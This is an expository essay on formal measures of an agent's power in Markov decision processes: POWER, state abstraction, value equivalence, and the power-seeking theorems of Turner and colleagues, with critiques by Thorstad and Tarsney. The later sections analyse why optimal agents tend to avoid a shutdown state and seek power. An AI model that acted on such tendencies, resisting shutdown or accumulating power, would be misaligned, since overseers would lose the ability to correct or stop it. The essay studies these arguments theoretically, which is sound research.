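| Versions of state 3 | Agent chooses | Chance chooses | Goals ignore the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.667 |
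| 100 | 0.990 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

With many versions to choose from, the agent can nearly always find one with a reward close to 1. If the version is picked at random instead, the expected reward approaches 1/2, because high and low rewards cancel out. The agent then effectively chooses between R(2) and a fixed reward of 1/2, and the larger of these averages 5/8.

Splitting can also change which of two states has more POWER. A state that leads to three absorbing states has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 at state 1 of the fork. But if state 3 is split into three versions and the agent can choose between them, POWER at state 1 rises to 4/5. State 1 then ranks above the state with three genuinely different destinations, even though its extra options differ only in the position of a pebble.

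Where the detail is in the environment also matters. Suppose we split state 1 instead, and both versions lead to the same states 2 and 3. For each goal, the optimal values of the two versions differ only by the difference in their rewards. POWER leaves out the reward of the present state, so both versions have the same POWER. Turner proves this for any two states with the same non-dominated next-state distributions.

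All the numbers in the table are correct, because each applies to a different class of goals. The original fork with three states already excluded goals that depend on the pebble, because a reward function can give state 3 only one number. Whoever chooses the states of a Markov decision process therefore also chooses which goals it can express. That person has to leave out the irrelevant details, because computing the landscape doesn't identify them.

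### Reward functions that depend only on features

An alternative is to keep the detailed states but restrict the reward functions. In his dissertation, Turner considers featurised utility functions, which have the form

u(o) = feat(o) · α

Here o is an outcome, feat(o) is a list of its features, and α is a list of weights that represents the goal. Successor features use rewards of the same form. Two outcomes with the same features have the same utility for every α.

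The expected utility of an uncertain outcome depends only on its expected features. If x gives the probability of each outcome and the matrix F lists each outcome's features, the expected utility is (Fx) · α. In the split fork, we can use one feature for being in state 2 and another for being in either version of state 3. The destinations 2, 3a and 3b have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). A coin toss between 3a and 3b also has the expected features (0, 1), so all the ways of going to state 3 are equivalent, and POWER is 2/3 again.

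Features also change which options are best for most goals. Without features, the agent's best destination is 3a or 3b for two thirds of goals, if it can choose freely and rewards are independent and uniform. With the two features above and independent uniform weights, that share falls to half.

Turner proves results of the first kind by swapping outcomes. Swapping state 2 with 3a or 3b turns every goal that favours state 2 into one that favours the other destination. He shows that this argument carries over to featurised goals if swapping the outcomes has the same effect on the feature matrix as swapping features. The split fork doesn't meet this condition, and the two-to-one advantage disappears. Swapping state 2 with 3a moves 3a's features but leaves 3b's in place, while swapping the two features affects both versions of state 3.

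### When goals ignore a detail but the agent still needs it

A detail that no goal mentions can still affect what the agent is able to achieve. Suppose that state 3b has a path to state 2, while state 3a still leads only to itself. For example, the agent might have the key to a gate in 3b but not in 3a. Every reward function gives both states the same reward, R(3). With γ = 1/2, the optimal values are

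V∗(3a, R) = 2R(3)

V∗(3b, R) = R(3) + max(R(2), R(3))

Having the key raises the optimal value for any goal that rewards state 2 more than state 3. We therefore can't leave the key out of the state description, even though no goal is about keys.

Researchers in reinforcement learning study when one can safely drop details under the name of state abstraction, which means treating groups of states as single states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey of the subject, gives the conditions for the strictest common kind, called bisimulation or model-irrelevance. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

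R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

and, for every group G,

sum over s′ in G of T(s₁, a, s′) = sum over s′ in G of T(s₂, a, s′)

States in the same group must have the same rewards and the same probability of moving to each group, but they can lead to different states within a group. In the original split fork, states 3a and 3b can share a group because each stays in the group forever. If 3b has a path to state 2, they can't share a group, because only 3b can leave it.

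Bisimulation preserves the optimal value of every state and every action. Repeated Bellman updates converge to the optimal values from a starting guess of 0 everywhere. All the states in a group start with the same value, and each update keeps their values equal because they have the same rewards and move to each group with the same probabilities. The optimal values are therefore also the same within each group and equal to those of the smaller environment.

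The condition on transitions doesn't depend on the reward function, so if the groups satisfy it, the argument works for every reward function that is constant within each group. The smaller environment then preserves the entire landscape for these reward functions. For example, the arrangement of the stars doesn't affect how the agent's own situation changes, so it can be left out if no goal depends on it.

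A simple algorithm finds the largest groups that work for a given class of goals. It first puts two states in the same group if each goal in the class gives them equal rewards. It then splits any group whose states have different probabilities of moving to some group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. The result is the unique coarsest grouping that refines the first one and satisfies the condition on transitions.

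If every reward function counts, the procedure starts with each state in its own group and can't combine any of them. If the only reward functions that count give every state the same reward, it starts with all states in one group and keeps them there. Turner's "ridiculous" ontology is therefore adequate for an agent that is indifferent between all states.

Bisimulation can keep more detail than the optimal values require, partly because it compares actions by name. If "left" at one state does what "right" does at another and vice versa, bisimulation can separate the two states even though an agent can achieve the same things from both, apart from visiting the starting state itself.

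### What weaker abstractions preserve

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five abstractions, of which bisimulation is the strictest. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each one preserves. All five take one reward function as given:

| Abstraction | What grouped states have in common | Optimal values preserved |
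|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards and probabilities of moving to each group | Those of every state and every action |
| Q^π | The value of every action under every policy | Those of every state and every action |
| Q∗ | The optimal value of every action | Those of every state and every action |
| a∗ | A best action and its value | Those of every state, but not of every action |
| π∗ | A best action | None in general |

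In the Q^π row, "every policy" means every policy that treats grouped states alike. Abstractions lower in the table preserve less, so they can combine more states.

The fork with a path from 3b to state 2 illustrates the last three rows. Suppose the agent has two actions, "stay" and "leave", and "leave" has no effect at 3a. With the reward function (0, 2, 3), state 3 is better than state 2, so 3a and 3b both have an optimal value of 6. But "leave" has an optimal value of 6 at 3a and 5 at 3b. The Q∗ abstraction therefore separates 3a and 3b, while the a∗ abstraction can combine them, because "stay" is a best action at both and has the same value.

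With the reward function (0, 3, 2), the optimal values are 4 at 3a and 5 at 3b, so the a∗ abstraction must also separate them. The π∗ abstraction can still combine them because "leave" is a best action at both.

Walsh and colleagues report that an optimal policy for the smaller environment is also optimal in the original one for every abstraction in the table except π∗. The fork shows how π∗ can fail. States 2 and 3 are both absorbing, so they have the same best actions and π∗ can group them together. But then both actions at state 1 lead to that group, and the agent can't tell which is better. For the reward function (0, 3, 2), it could get a value of 2 instead of 3.

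The results are slightly different for Q-learning, a method that estimates the optimal value of each action from experience. It converges to the right values with the first three abstractions. With a∗, it may not converge unless the agent collects its experience with a fixed policy, but the actions with the highest estimates are optimal either way. With π∗, those actions can be suboptimal.

An abstraction that preserves optimal values for many goals can group two states only if each goal's own abstraction allows it. Walsh and colleagues use this idea to transfer abstractions between tasks. Their algorithm solves a sample of tasks, finds which state features each task's abstraction needs, and keeps every feature that at least one task needs. It then ignores the rest in a new task.

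Their example is a small grid where the state consists of the agent's two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour or the counter anywhere, at a cost. Changing the counter always costs the same, but changing the colour costs more for some colours than for others. The algorithm kept different features depending on the abstraction:

| Abstraction | Features kept |
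|---|---|
| Q∗ | X, Y and colour |
| a∗ | X and Y |
| π∗ | X |

The counter is irrelevant in all three cases. The colour affects the value of changing the colour, which the agent never needs to do, so only the Q∗ abstraction keeps it. The Y coordinate affects how much the agent can achieve but not its best action, so the π∗ abstraction drops it. As a result, standard planning methods that use only X find a suboptimal policy.

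The guarantees for new tasks assume a large sample, and Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is rare. Including arbitrary reward functions over states can instead make every feature relevant, because even one reward function drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely gives any two states different optimal values.

### Value equivalence

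State abstraction reduces the number of states. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) instead ask how wrong a model of the environment's rewards and transition probabilities can be without affecting the agent's calculations. For a policy π and any function v that assigns each state a number, one Bellman update computes the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

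In the split fork, where a coin decides between 3a and 3b, a model that always predicts 3a is wrong about the transition. But it is equivalent to the true model for all functions that give 3a and 3b the same number. If the rewards also ignore the pebble, updating any such function gives another that ignores it. Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with the wrong model then gives the same solution as planning with the true one, so the wrong model preserves the optimal values for every goal that ignores the pebble.

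For a single goal, a model can differ much more from the true environment and still give the right optimal values. It is enough for the model to have the right rewards and to match the true environment's Bellman update of that goal's optimal value function under every policy. That function then also satisfies the model's Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution, so it is the model's optimal value function too.

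With the reward function (0, 3, 2), the optimal values in the original fork are 3, 6 and 4. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that moving from state 1 towards state 3 leads back to state 1 with probability 2/3 and to state 2 with probability 1/3. The expected optimal value of the next state is then 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4, the same as if the agent had reached state 3. The model therefore gives the right optimal values for this reward function, even though it contains no way of getting from state 1 to state 3. With the reward function (0, 2, 3), however, it gives state 1 an optimal value of 2, when the true value is 3.

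Grimm and colleagues argue that ignoring such differences is useful when a model can't represent the whole environment. They collected data by taking random actions in a four-room maze, the game Catch and a pole-balancing task. They trained models of limited capacity on this data, used them for planning and tested the resulting policies in the real environments. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to make the observed transitions as likely as possible, especially when capacity was tightly limited. The agent had a single task in each environment. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise describes the ignored aspects as unrelated to "the task of interest".

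Adding policies or functions to the sets can only reduce the number of equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues also bound how many numbers in an equivalent model can still vary freely. The split fork with the coin has four states and two actions, so its transition probabilities have 24 free numbers when nothing restricts them. If a model has to agree with the true one under all policies, but only for functions that ignore the pebble, at most 8 remain. For each of the eight combinations of state and action, the model can vary only in how it divides the probability of going to state 3 between 3a and 3b.

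If the model has to agree for all functions, only the true model qualifies. This requirement is stricter than preserving the landscape. If we add a gamble between states 2 and 3 to the original fork, the optimal values are the same whatever its odds. But value equivalence under all policies also covers policies that take the gamble, so a model with the wrong odds is not value equivalent.

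## Which reward functions to count and how to weigh them

The choice of states limits which goals a reward function can express, but it doesn't determine how much each goal should count. An average such as POWER needs a weight for every reward function. The weights are hard to choose because reward functions have no common scale and the environment gives no reason to prefer one probability distribution over another.

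### Scale

Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the same policies optimal, but it also multiplies every optimal value by ten, so that function counts ten times as much in an average across reward functions.

Suppose an agent in the three-state fork is equally likely to have the goal of being in state 2, (0, 1, 0), or in state 3, (0, 0, 1). Both states then have a POWER of 1/2. If we write the first goal as (0, 10, 0), POWER rises to 5 at state 2 and stays at 1/2 at state 3, even though an agent with either goal would act as before.

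Rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1 can weight goals unevenly, because a function's highest and lowest rewards may be in states that the agent can never reach. Suppose the second goal is (10, 0, 1), which becomes (1, 0, 0.1) after rescaling. POWER at state 3 is then only 0.05, compared with 0.5 at state 2. The second goal has lost most of its weight because of the reward in state 1, which the agent can't return to from either state. Rescaling by the best and worst future rewards available from state 1 would make the two goals count equally again, but it requires choosing a starting state.

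### The choice of distribution

With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 at state 1 and 1/2 at state 2. The difference of 1/6 is what the option of going to state 3 adds. Lowering all of state 3's possible rewards by 1/2 reduces this gain to 1/48. Lowering them by 1 eliminates the gain even though the agent can still go to state 3, because state 2's reward is then at least as high under every reward function.

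Turner and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where the agent's goal is certain to be a particular terminal state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even though an agent there has no choices left.

The distribution matters even if every state's reward is an independent draw from the same one. Turner proves that changing it can change which action is most often optimal. For example, suppose an agent can either go to absorbing state 2 or spend one step in state 3 and then stay in state 4 forever. With γ = 1/2, it has to compare R(2) with ½R(3) + ½R(4). The result depends on how we draw the rewards:

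| Each state's reward | Goals for which state 2 is better |
|---|---|
| A uniform draw between 0 and 1 | 50.0% |
| The square root of a uniform draw (mostly high) | 52.8% |
| The square of a uniform draw (mostly low) | 45.9% |

A route through two states has more chances than a shorter route to include a bad state when most rewards are high, or a good one when most are low.

States 2 and 3 have equal POWER in every row, since neither offers a further choice. So the POWER an action leads to does not determine how often it is optimal. An early theorem related how often some of the agent's possible futures are optimal to the POWER they contribute. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* concedes that the theorem is uninformative unless we already know how often those futures are optimal.

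### Dominance

We can avoid weights by ranking one state above another only if it is at least as good for every reward function. This relation, called dominance, doesn't depend on the scale of the reward functions or on a distribution over them, but it leaves many pairs of states unranked.

If the reward for the current state counts, no state dominates another, because each state is strictly better than every other under the reward function that rewards only that state.

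Dominance becomes possible if we leave out the present reward, as POWER does. After the usual rescaling, the future reward in the fork is max(R(2), R(3)) at state 1, R(2) at state 2 and R(3) at state 3. State 1 therefore dominates the other two, and its POWER is at least as high as theirs under any distribution. Neither state 2 nor state 3 dominates the other.

One state dominates another exactly when the convex hull of its future visit distributions contains the other's. A state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there dominates all others, because its future reward is the highest in the environment.

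A single forced step is enough to prevent dominance. Suppose a further state leads only to state 1 of the fork. At γ = 1/2 with uniform rewards, the further state has a POWER of 0.583 and state 1 has a POWER of 0.667. But if only state 1 has a reward, the future reward is 1/2 at the further state and 0 at state 1, because the agent is about to leave state 1 for good. State 1 therefore doesn't dominate the further state.

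Dominance is more useful for comparing two versions of an environment. For a single agent that chooses optimally, a version with an extra action is always at least as good.

### Permutations of a reward function

Turner and colleagues compare states that don't dominate each other by moving the same rewards around among the states. Suppose that the environment also contains an absorbing state 4, separate from the fork, and take a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other three. It has four versions:

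| State with the reward | Future reward at state 1 | Future reward at state 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

Two versions favour state 1, one favours state 4, and one favours neither. The set of all versions of a reward function is called its orbit. In this sense, a state is better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour it as favour the other state.

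State 1 satisfies this for every orbit. If a version favours state 4, then R(4) is greater than both R(2) and R(3), and swapping R(2) and R(4) gives a version that favours state 1. The swap never turns two different versions into the same one, so at least as many versions favour state 1 as favour state 4.

The general theorem uses the same idea. If we can relabel the states so that every visit distribution available at s′ becomes one available at s, then for every discount rate, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over reward functions. "Most" refers to the versions of a distribution that we get by moving its rewards among the states. For example, if the agent is certain to want state 4, then state 4 has more POWER than state 1, but two of the other three versions reverse the order.

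A second theorem applies when two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. If one part contains a relabelled copy of the options in the other, the action leading to it is optimal for at least as many versions of each reward function.

These results are called power-seeking theorems. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can enter a terminal state, which represents being shut down, or either of two rooms where it still has choices. The theorem implies that entering a room is optimal more often than shutting down, in the permutation sense. The result doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which action is optimal.

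Counting goals instead of averaging values ignores how much each goal gains or loses, and it can produce a circle. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have one of three goals, which rank absorbing states 2, 3 and 4 as follows:

- 2, then 3, then 4
- 3, then 4, then 2
- 4, then 2, then 3

Two of the three goals prefer state 2 to state 3, two prefer state 3 to state 4, and two prefer state 4 to state 2, so counting goals can't rank these three states overall.

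### Larger majorities

The first theorems guarantee that their result holds for at least half of the versions that aren't ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves larger majorities when several exchanges are available.

They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man game that can end with a ghost, an apple or a cherry. The ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, while the other two outcomes require staying alive. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A fruit has the highest utility in four of them, so avoiding the ghost is best in two thirds of the cases.

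Let B be one set of outcomes, A another, and θ the goal or other setting that determines the agent's decision. B has an n-to-1 majority if, for every θ,

(versions of θ that favour B) ≥ n × (versions of θ that favour A)

The original result is the case n = 1. To prove a larger majority, we need n ways of rearranging the settings, each of which turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The rearranged settings must all be allowed, and no two can be the same. Each setting that favours A then corresponds to n different settings that favour B.

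Turner and Tadepalli also apply this to the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, comparing moving down with four other actions. If the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to move down. No single one of those four has an advantage over moving down.

The theorem requires that changing the agent's setting can redirect its decisions, a property called retargetability. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always moves down, whatever its setting.

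### When the counting argument fails

A critic of the power-seeking theorems gave the example of a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has four states in a row, and the car can stay where it is or move on but can't go back. As γ approaches 1, its POWER with uniform rewards is 4/5 in the first state, 3/4 in the second, 2/3 in the third and 1/2 in the last. Staying in the first state keeps POWER highest, but it is optimal only for the quarter of goals that rank that state first. For the other three quarters, the best policy is to move to a state with less POWER.

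The theorem about actions doesn't apply, because staying and moving on lead to overlapping parts of the street. Turner replied that the car still stays out of the last state under most goals. This is true, since an earlier state ranks highest under three quarters of them, but the car gives up POWER at each step.

The argument can also fail when transitions are random. Suppose each move from state 1 of the fork succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leads to the wrong branch. State 4 still guarantees one outcome, so no relabelling can turn its visit distribution into one available at state 1.

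If only one of the four states has a reward of 1, the count is the same as before, two versions to one in favour of state 1. But if three states have a reward of 1 and the other has 0, the majority reverses:

| State with reward 0 | Future reward at state 1 | Future reward at state 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Two versions now favour state 4 and only one favours state 1. An agent that likes most states benefits from the certainty of state 4, while an agent that likes only one state benefits from having two to aim for. So knowing that the goals treat all states alike is not enough to rank these positions.

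### Which rankings hold for all symmetric distributions

Tarsney examines which comparisons of power still hold when we know almost nothing about an agent's goal. He uses finite decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. The agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, and cares only about the final outcome. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. A position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

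Tarsney considers every distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is. Every region of possible utility functions with positive volume must have positive probability. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero. He doesn't assume that utilities are uniformly distributed or independent.

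He then compares positions in four ways:

| What the first position offers | How often an agent with a random goal chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the second position's lotteries and others besides | More often than the second |
| A set of lotteries that contains all of the second's in its interior | Almost always |
| A relabelled copy of the second's lotteries and others besides | At least as often as the second |
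| A set of lotteries that contains a relabelled copy of the second's in its interior | More often than the second |

A lottery is in the interior if the position also offers every lottery close enough to it. The agent can then always move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Agents choose at random when they are indifferent between the two positions.

The first two comparisons resemble dominance, and the last two resemble the permutation argument. Tarsney admits that the first two conditions are very demanding, because most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others.

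He also proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the more common choice for every distribution that meets the three conditions. With four possible outcomes, his example works as follows. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the others have a probability of 1/6 each. The best expected utilities are:

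| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes have utility 1, one has 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome has utility 1, three have 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, and one that is hard to please prefers to favour the good one. Distributions that satisfy Tarsney's conditions can come as close as we like to either case, so no ranking of the two positions is right for both. Tarsney considers measuring power by the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes, averaged over the sets. This would rank every pair of positions, but by the theorem its ranking couldn't always match what random agents prefer.

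The problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent can do better than that, however easy or hard the agent is to please. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining that much control than when many others hold power and seeking more has serious drawbacks.

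### Comparing goal by goal

Another option is to choose a limited set of goals and compare the optimal values for each one separately. Turner proposed such a standard in a 2020 post, "Non-Obstruction". An artificial agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals if people are at least as able to achieve each of them with the agent switched on as they would be if it were left off.

For example, suppose a person in state 1 of the fork has one of two goals, to be in state 2 or to be in state 3. Each path works half the time and otherwise leads to a worthless absorbing state. With γ = 1/2 and a reward of 1 in the desired state, the optimal value is 0.5 for both goals. Switching on a machine makes the path to state 2 certain but reduces the success rate of the path to state 3 to 40%. The optimal values become 1 and 0.4, which raises their average from 0.5 to 0.7. But the machine obstructs the second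 goal, so it fails the test if both goals are in the set.

The comparison doesn't require a common scale, since multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies its value by ten whether the machine is on or off. It also doesn't require a probability for each goal. Someone does have to choose which goals to include, though, and adding a goal can make the test harder to pass but never easier. The test becomes a form of dominance between the two situations if the set includes all reward functions. If the only goal is being in state 2, the machine passes even if it completely blocks the path to state 3.

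The test also can't weigh a large gain for one goal against a tiny loss for another. This is an advantage if the set contains goals a person might have and the person doesn't want to gamble on which one it will turn out to be. The test is less useful for choosing between two machines that each obstruct a different goal.

### Goals that nobody has

A reader of Harris and Suo's gridworld experiments asked why one should average over reward functions. The reader imagined a machine that is extremely good at making paperclips but very badly suited to anything else, which people would still call powerful.

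POWER gives a low value in such a case. Suppose an agent at state 1 of the fork can only move to state 2, which is where it wants to be. It achieves its own goal as well as any agent could, but its POWER with uniform rewards is 1/2, the value for having no choice. The optimal value for its actual goal reflects this success, while the average over reward functions measures how useful the position is when we don't know the goal. Even then, goals that nobody could plausibly have should get little weight.

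The same reader asked whether babies would have more power than adults, since every decision in a finite life rules something out. But POWER discounts distant rewards, and a baby has to wait years before it can act on most choices.

To see how much this matters, suppose the baby has 18 forced steps before it chooses between nine absorbing states, while the adult can choose between three immediately. With independent uniform rewards, their POWER is:

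| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | 0.560 | 0.834 |
| Adult | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The adult has more POWER when γ is 0.9, but the baby has more when γ is 0.99. A high enough γ therefore does give the result that the reader found strange. The calculation also assumes that the baby will follow the best policy for its goal, so gaining knowledge and skills takes time but carries no risk of failure.

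### From possible goals to likely ones

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) questions whether the theorems support the claim that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. One of his objections is that a result about most reward functions has no bearing on what a particular agent does, because the agent acts on its own reward function. If it is uncertain about the rewards, its probabilities already include the possibilities it takes seriously, so it has no reason to consider other permutations of the reward function.

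We can instead read "most" as a claim about how easily the agent could have had a different goal. But supporting that claim requires evidence about how the agent's designers and environment shape its goal. Thorstad compares the argument to counting what a person could do on meeting an old lady. The person could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her.

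Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial answer by applying their theorem to training as well as to finished agents. They speculate that different reward settings would train different goals into an advanced system, and that more capable training methods would be easier to redirect by changing those settings. If so, many possible settings would produce agents that seek power. It is still unclear how often designers would choose those settings, or how often training would produce such agents by accident.

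Thorstad also considers a version of the two-room example that replaces the terminal state with a large network of harmless states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between states and do things like count sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of the options in each room. By the same theorem, entering it is then optimal at least as often as entering either room.

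Thorstad argues that if we accept this conclusion, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. We could reject it because a sensible agent would regard all the states of Dreamland as much the same, but that reason depends on what the agent values instead of on counting permutations. We would then also have to ask what the agent values in the cases of shutdown and the two rooms.

The theorem does allow restrictions on the goals, since Turner and Tadepalli require every rearranged goal to be one we consider possible. If all possible goals give the states of Dreamland equal rewards, swapping one of those rewards with the reward of a state in a room usually produces a goal that isn't allowed, so the argument for entering Dreamland fails. But using this defence means accepting part of Thorstad's point, because it relies on knowing which differences between states the agent cares about.

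An agent that seeks power doesn't always have to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any other suggests. Each has absolute power over the order, and none has to reduce anyone else's power to get it. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but his theorems don't establish when it is.

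## What an agent believes it can achieve and what is possible

Turner's 2020 post uses "attainable utility landscape" for two different quantities. Turner warns that "the landscape is not the territory", because an agent works out its attainable utilities from its beliefs, which can differ from what is possible. But the appendix defines the landscape by optimal values, which depend on the true transition probabilities whether or not the agent knows them.

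Turner's account of impact relies on the informal version. He holds that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. In one of his exercises, the reader's only goal is to reach a grey tile in a maze, and the route to the tile then closes. Turner told one reader that this feels like a setback only to someone who understands the maze's rules well enough to realise what has happened. That reader objected that without knowing the rules, they would never have expected to reach the tile and so would have lost nothing. Turner called the criticism fair and admitted he had forgotten to mention that the tile is reachable at first. The optimal value falls when the route closes, but the agent may find out later or never.

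The same reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose customer names a destination. The news changes what the driver is about to do. But Turner says it has no impact, in his sense, if the driver doesn't mind where the customer goes, because it doesn't change how well the driver expects to do.

### One safe, several values

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code, so there are 10,000 possibilities. A person has one attempt, and opening the safe gives a reward of 1. The correct code is 4719.

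Some sequence of key presses opens the safe, so the optimal value is 1 for anyone who can reach the keypad. What people can plan for, and what their plans achieve, depends on what they believe:

| The person | Best possible result | Best expected result given the person's beliefs | True expected result of the person's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no idea and picks a code at random | 1 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
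| Is sure that the code is 2580 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is sure that the door is welded shut | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last person doesn't bother to try.

To write these quantities as formulas, let U(π, M) be the expected total reward of plan π in environment M, for a fixed reward function. A plan can take into account everything the agent has observed so far. Let M₀ be the true environment and b(M) the probability that the agent gives to environment M. The best possible result is

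max over π of U(π, M₀)

and the belief-relative attainable utility is

max over π of [ sum over M of b(M) × U(π, M) ]

If π_b is the plan that achieves this second maximum, its true expected result is U(π_b, M₀). This cannot exceed the best possible result, because π_b is one of the plans that the first maximum is taken over. The belief-relative value can be higher than the best possible result if the agent's beliefs are wrong. For example, if a person is certain that an empty safe contains a prize, the belief-relative value is 1 and the best possible result is 0.

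Turner's 2018 definition depended on the agent's beliefs, because it used the agent's own model of what it would observe. His later work on Markov decision processes uses the environment's true transitions.

The optimal value also depends on how we describe the safe. If we treated the code as a random number generated after the person has pressed the keys, the optimal value would be 1/10,000 for everyone. It can be 1 only if the code is already part of the environment when the person acts. Someone who doesn't know the code can't tell these two safes apart.

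### The value of information

We can also ask how well the agent would do on average if it learned which environment it was in before choosing a plan. This is the hindsight value:

sum over M of b(M) × [ max over π of U(π, M) ]

The hindsight value (the expectation of a maximum) is never smaller than the belief-relative value (the maximum of an expectation). In each environment, the best plan for that environment does at least as well as π_b, so the same holds when we average over environments.

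The difference between the hindsight value and the belief-relative value is the value of perfect information, the most reward an agent should give up to learn which environment it is in. For the person with no idea of the code, the hindsight value is 1 and the belief-relative value is 1/10,000, so learning the code is worth 0.9999.

The person who is sure the code is 2580 has a hindsight value of 1 and a belief-relative value of 1, and so expects to gain nothing from information about the code. Yet this person would benefit most from looking it up, because their plan is certain to fail.

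Partial information can be worth surprisingly little. If the person learns the digits one at a time, the chance of opening the safe rises as follows:

| Digits known | Chance of opening the safe | Gain from learning one more digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | |

Learning each digit of the safe's code rules out nine tenths of the remaining codes, but learning the last digit accounts for nine tenths of the total value. Information has no value if it can't change the agent's plan. For example, learning when the manufacturer built the safe helps only if it makes some codes more likely than others.

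### Beliefs as states

An agent often learns while it acts, so its best plan must allow for what it might find out. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent sees only observations that depend on the state. The usual solution is to treat the agent's belief as the state. Bayes' rule gives the next belief after each action and observation, and the current belief gives the probability of each observation. The agent therefore knows the transition probabilities between beliefs even when it doesn't know the environment, so it can use the Bellman equation. Belief-relative attainable utility is then an ordinary optimal value in a larger environment whose states are beliefs.

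For example, suppose that the person can keep trying, with one attempt per step, and that all untried codes are equally likely. The belief depends only on how many codes are left. If W(n) is the value with n codes left, then

W(n) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × γ × W(n − 1)

with W(1) = 1. The solution is W(n) = (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹)/n. With all 10,000 codes left, it is 0.0002 at γ = 1/2, about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.63 at γ = 0.9999. The optimal value is 1 in each case. Ignorance costs a patient agent much less when a failed attempt does no harm.

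The same method determines when to gather information before acting. Suppose again that the person has only one attempt, but a note with the code lies in the next room, and fetching it takes one step. If the person gives probability q to the most likely code, trying it immediately is worth q. Fetching the note first is worth γ, because the person will then certainly open the safe, but one step later. The person should therefore fetch the note if q is less than γ. At γ = 0.9, someone who is 95% sure of the code should try it immediately.

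Few problems are this simple. If the codes had different probabilities, the belief would have to record which ones the person had already tried, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of tried codes. Exact planning over beliefs is infeasible for most environments that aren't small.

### Not knowing the goal

POWER involves a similar assumption about goals, because it averages optimal values for agents that each know their reward function before acting. In that respect, POWER is a hindsight value, and the hindsight inequality corresponds to Turner's result that learning the reward function before acting never leaves the agent worse off.

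In the three-state fork with uniform rewards, POWER at state 1 is 2/3, but an agent that has to choose a branch before it finds out which state it prefers can expect only 1/2, the same as in state 2. Having two options therefore adds 1/6 to the reward an agent can expect, but only if it knows which state it prefers before it chooses.

### Plans that no one can find

Even an agent that has all the relevant information may not be able to use it. Suppose a plate on the safe shows a 600-digit product of two large primes, with a note that the code is the middle four digits of the larger prime. An agent with unlimited computing power would factor the number and open the safe, so both the optimal value and the belief-relative value are 1. But no known method can factor a well-chosen number of this size in a reasonable time, so a real person is no better off than without the plate.

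The formula for belief-relative value leaves out this limit, because it assumes that the agent works out every consequence of what it knows and compares every plan. Restricting the agent to programs that run quickly doesn't solve the problem. The best program for this safe is very short and runs in an instant, because it only enters 4719, but nobody has a way to identify it.

Research on bounded optimality, which looks for the best program a given machine can run, avoids this by judging a program over a set of problems the agent might face. A program that always enters 4719 opens one safe in 10,000 if the safes have random codes. The result depends on which problems are chosen, and finding the best program is usually intractable.

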